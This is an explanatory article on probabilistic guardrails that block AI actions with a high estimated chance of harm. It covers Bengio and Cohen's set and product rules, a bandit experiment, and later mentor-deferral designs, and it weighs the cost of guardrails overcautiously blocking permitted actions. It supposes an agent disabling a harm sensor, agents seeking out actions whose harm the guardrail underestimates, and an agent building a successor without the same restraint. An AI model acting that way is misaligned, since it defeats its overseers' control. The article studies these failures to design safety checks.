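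Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use an earlier result that limits how far the true theory's posterior can fall. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior never drops below δ times the theory's prior. This holds because 1 divided by the true theory's posterior does not rise on average. Suppose the factory coin really is loaded toward heads. This number starts at 1/0.5 = 2. A head, which has probability 0.9, takes it to 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, and a tail, which has probability 0.1, takes it to 1/0.1 = 10, so its average after one toss is still 2. The researchers compare this number to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. Such a price has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value, because otherwise buyers could expect to profit by waiting to sell at that price.

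The set rule builds on this. Rank the theories from most to least probable, and keep theory T if

P(T | D) ≥ α × (total posterior of T and every theory ranked above it)

If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always in the set S of theories kept. It follows that

P(harm | x, true theory, D) ≤ highest value of P(harm | x, T, D) for any T in S

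at every step and for every action the agent might consider. The theories no longer have to be distinct, but the other conditions are demanding:

- The true theory needs a prior above zero, or the posterior can settle on a false one.
- Someone has to know a number that the true theory's prior exceeds, in order to choose α.
- The posteriors have to be exact.
- Harm has to be a yes-or-no event to which every theory assigns a probability.

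### The exploding bandit

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the rules on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an arm and receives a random reward. There were ten arms, each with ten features that the agent could see were either on or off. A hidden vector of ten 0s and 1s determined which features counted toward the reward, so there were 1,024 possible vectors, all equally probable at the start. An arm's average reward was the number of its "on" features that counted, and individual rewards varied around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

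If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The threshold was the average reward expected of the best of the ten arms, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous. This was meant to imitate cases where a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety. The agent favoured arms with high expected rewards but chose partly at random. An episode lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if the guardrail blocked every arm.

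The experiment ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. One of the four guardrails used the true vector, which shows what a guardrail with perfect knowledge could do.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | Near zero with a strict limit, frequent with a limit of 10% | Generally higher than with averaging |
| Averaging | None with a strict limit, frequent with a looser one | Generally lower than with true probabilities |
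| Set rule, α near 0 | Few, even with a looser limit | Low, because it blocked almost every arm |
| Set rule, middling α | Sometimes more than averaging, sometimes fewer | Sometimes lower than averaging, sometimes higher |
| Set rule, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, but early deaths reduced it with a limit of 10% |
| Product rule | Few | Low, much like the set rule with α near 0 |

Even the cheating guardrail had many deaths at a 10% limit because the limit applies to each action separately. Twenty-five actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of death. Keeping the risk for the whole episode under 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% per action.

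A second test measured how often the set rule's estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. The theorem guarantees a rate of at least 1 − 1,024α, so it guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. For larger values of α, the measured rate was well above the guaranteed minimum, but mostly because of fairly safe arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low, so the overall rate was a poor guide to the cases that mattered most.

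### What the guarantee costs

Limiting the chance of failure to 5% requires an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The set then includes theories whose posterior is 20,000 times smaller than that of the theories ranked above them.

The set rule blocks nearly every arm in the bandit because, before the first step, the set contains all 1,024 vectors, including the one in which every feature adds to the reward. The explosion threshold is about 4.1. With a limit of 10%, the set rule allows only arms with at most two active features, and a typical arm has five. In more than half of all episodes, it blocks all ten arms and the episode ends before the first step. Averaging allows arms with up to four active features and blocks all ten arms only about 1% of the time.

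Data rule out the unlikely theories slowly. If a false vector is off by 1 about an arm's average reward, each reward from that arm provides half a nat of evidence against it on average. Pushing it below the cut-off takes about 20 such rewards, and an episode has only 25 steps.

Raising α makes the guardrail usable, but the guarantee no longer holds. With α = 0.1, the initial set contains only ten of the 1,024 equally probable vectors, and which ten depends on how the program breaks ties.

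Real problems would be far worse than the bandit. Under Bengio's preferred prior, which halves with each extra bit of theory length, including a true theory of 100 bits (about a dozen typed characters) would require an α below 4 × 10⁻³². A set that includes theories this improbable will contain one that predicts harm from almost any action.

Overcaution can also perpetuate itself. In the example with theories A and B, two harmless trials of the action would lower B's posterior from 10% to 1.8%, and the product rule would then allow it. But the rule blocks both trials, so evidence against B has to come from another source.

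### Worst case or average?

When the harm and benefit of a single action are fixed, the argument that one probability is enough favours averaging. If the limit of 0.1 correctly balances harm against benefit, an action with an average risk of 0.078 is worth taking. If the weights are correct and the average is below the limit, there is also at most a 10% chance that the true probability of harm is at least ten times the limit.

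The product and set rules are also sensitive to how finely someone divides the theories, and can stop being cautious even when the predictions about harm stay the same. Suppose theory B is split into 100 variants that make the same prediction about harm, each with a posterior of 0.001. The average is still 0.078, but the product for each variant is now 0.0006. This is less than A's 0.018, so the product rule uses A's estimate of 2% and allows the action. The set rule also allows it unless α is below about 0.001.

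The case for using the worst plausible theory to decide whether to block an action is strongest when the first mistake is irreversible. In the example, a guardrail that averages over theories would allow the action. If harm followed, B's posterior would rise to 77% and the average probability of harm to 0.47, so the guardrail would block the next attempt, but only after a first harm that could be catastrophic.

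Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe another case where data arrive too late. One theory says that a sensor records harm whenever harm occurs, and another defines harm as whatever the sensor records. As long as the sensor works, the two theories make the same predictions, so no observation changes the odds between them. If the second theory starts out 20 times as probable, an action that disables the sensor and is certain to cause harm has an average harm probability of 0.048, and averaging would allow it. The set rule, with a small enough α, would keep both theories and block the first attempt at tampering.

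The experiment provides little support for the set rule over averaging, since the two performed similarly when α was in the middle of its range. But the bandit was a favourable test for averaging because the prior was exactly right, the program could compute the posterior exactly, and a death ended only one episode out of 10,000. The experiment doesn't show how the rules compare when the weights are wrong, which is when a designer would most want the extra caution.

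### Later designs

The guardrail that Bengio and others proposed in 2026 uses averaging. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, it compares the Predictor's estimate of harm if the system releases an answer with its estimate if the system withholds the answer:

increase in risk = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

The system withholds the answer if this increase in log-odds reaches a threshold. If withholding leaves a 1% risk and releasing raises it to 7.8%, the increase is 2.13, whether the 7.8% comes from noise or from disagreement between theories. This version needs only two estimates from the Predictor and no search for a cautious theory, but it loses the distinction between noise and disagreement that made the earlier rules block the action.

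The design also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may not be true when someone asks how to treat a poisoning. A series of individually acceptable answers can also add up to an unacceptable risk. If 100 answers each add 0.05 to the log-odds of harm and the increases accumulate, they multiply the odds by about 148. The paper suggests giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers, but leaves the details to future work.

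Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get caution out of averaging by changing the stakes. Their agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior includes theories in which the reward could fall to −L, a very large loss. If theories with a total posterior of p predict that loss from now on, the agent's expected reward is at most

1 − (L + 1) × p

The agent hands control to a trusted mentor, which could be a person or another AI system, when its expected reward falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, this happens once p reaches 0.2%. So if the possible loss is large enough, averaging works much like a worst-case rule with a cut-off.

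The agent defers to a mentor when faced with something new because its prior covers every computable environment, including ones where any given new event leads to disaster. After years of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from novelty and a lot to lose. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for a large enough L, the agent is never the first to cause an event with a short description, and leaves that to a mentor. If the mentors would never cause a certain catastrophe, the agent won't either.

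They also limit how often the agent defers for safety, which is the kind of bound on overcaution that the 2024 paper lacked. The expected number of such steps over the agent's whole lifetime is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/prior of the true theory)

where γ is the rate at which the agent discounts future rewards. With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and a prior of 1/1,024, the bound is about 690,000 steps. That is finite, but it could be a long time for a human mentor. Each extra bit in the description of a catastrophe also doubles the L needed to rule it out, and so doubles the bound.

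A blocked action produces no evidence, but the mentor solves this problem because the agent can learn from actions that the mentor tries. Useful actions that no mentor would take may stay blocked, including any that require more skill than the mentors have. The agent is also a mathematical ideal that no computer can run, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not tested an approximation. They also point out that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

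Some overcaution may be unavoidable. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every program with a given dangerous behaviour and allow all the others. A guardrail that blocks every dangerous program must therefore also block some safe ones. The theorem doesn't establish how many, and it doesn't rule out a guardrail that allows a small chance of error, as the probabilistic rules do.

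### What a working guardrail needs

Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, expects more computing power to tighten the bounds. The same article and the paper behind it list what is still missing:

| Requirement | Suggested approach |
|---|---|
| A limit on how much the guardrail overestimates harm | Learn from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour |
| Posterior probabilities that a computer can calculate | Train a neural network to estimate them |
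| A quick way to find the cautious theory | Sample theories in proportion to posterior times harm |
| Theories small enough to work with | Derive bounds from partial explanations |
| A definition of harm in ordinary language | Keep a probability for each interpretation of the words |
| A correction for the network's errors | Add a safety margin, once someone can measure the errors |

The third approach fits the product rule well. Sampling theories in proportion to posterior times probability of harm is the same as sampling from the posterior conditional on the action being harmful. In the example, this would select theory B 77% of the time, compared with 10% under the ordinary posterior.

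Errors in the network matter more for the set rule than for averaging. If the network gives a far-fetched theory a posterior of 0.0001 instead of 0.000001, the average changes by less than 0.0001. But with α at 0.00005, the theory enters the set and can block the action on its own. If the network instead gives a theory too low a posterior, the set could lose the only theory that predicts a real danger.

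An agent that proposes many actions tends to find the ones whose harm the guardrail underestimates, just as a planner finds plans that its simulator overrates. A safety margin based on the network's average error would be too small for those actions. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Predictor's risk estimates with other controls that are at least partly independent of it. For example, running a software patch in an isolated copy of the system first might reveal a harm that all the Predictor's theories missed.
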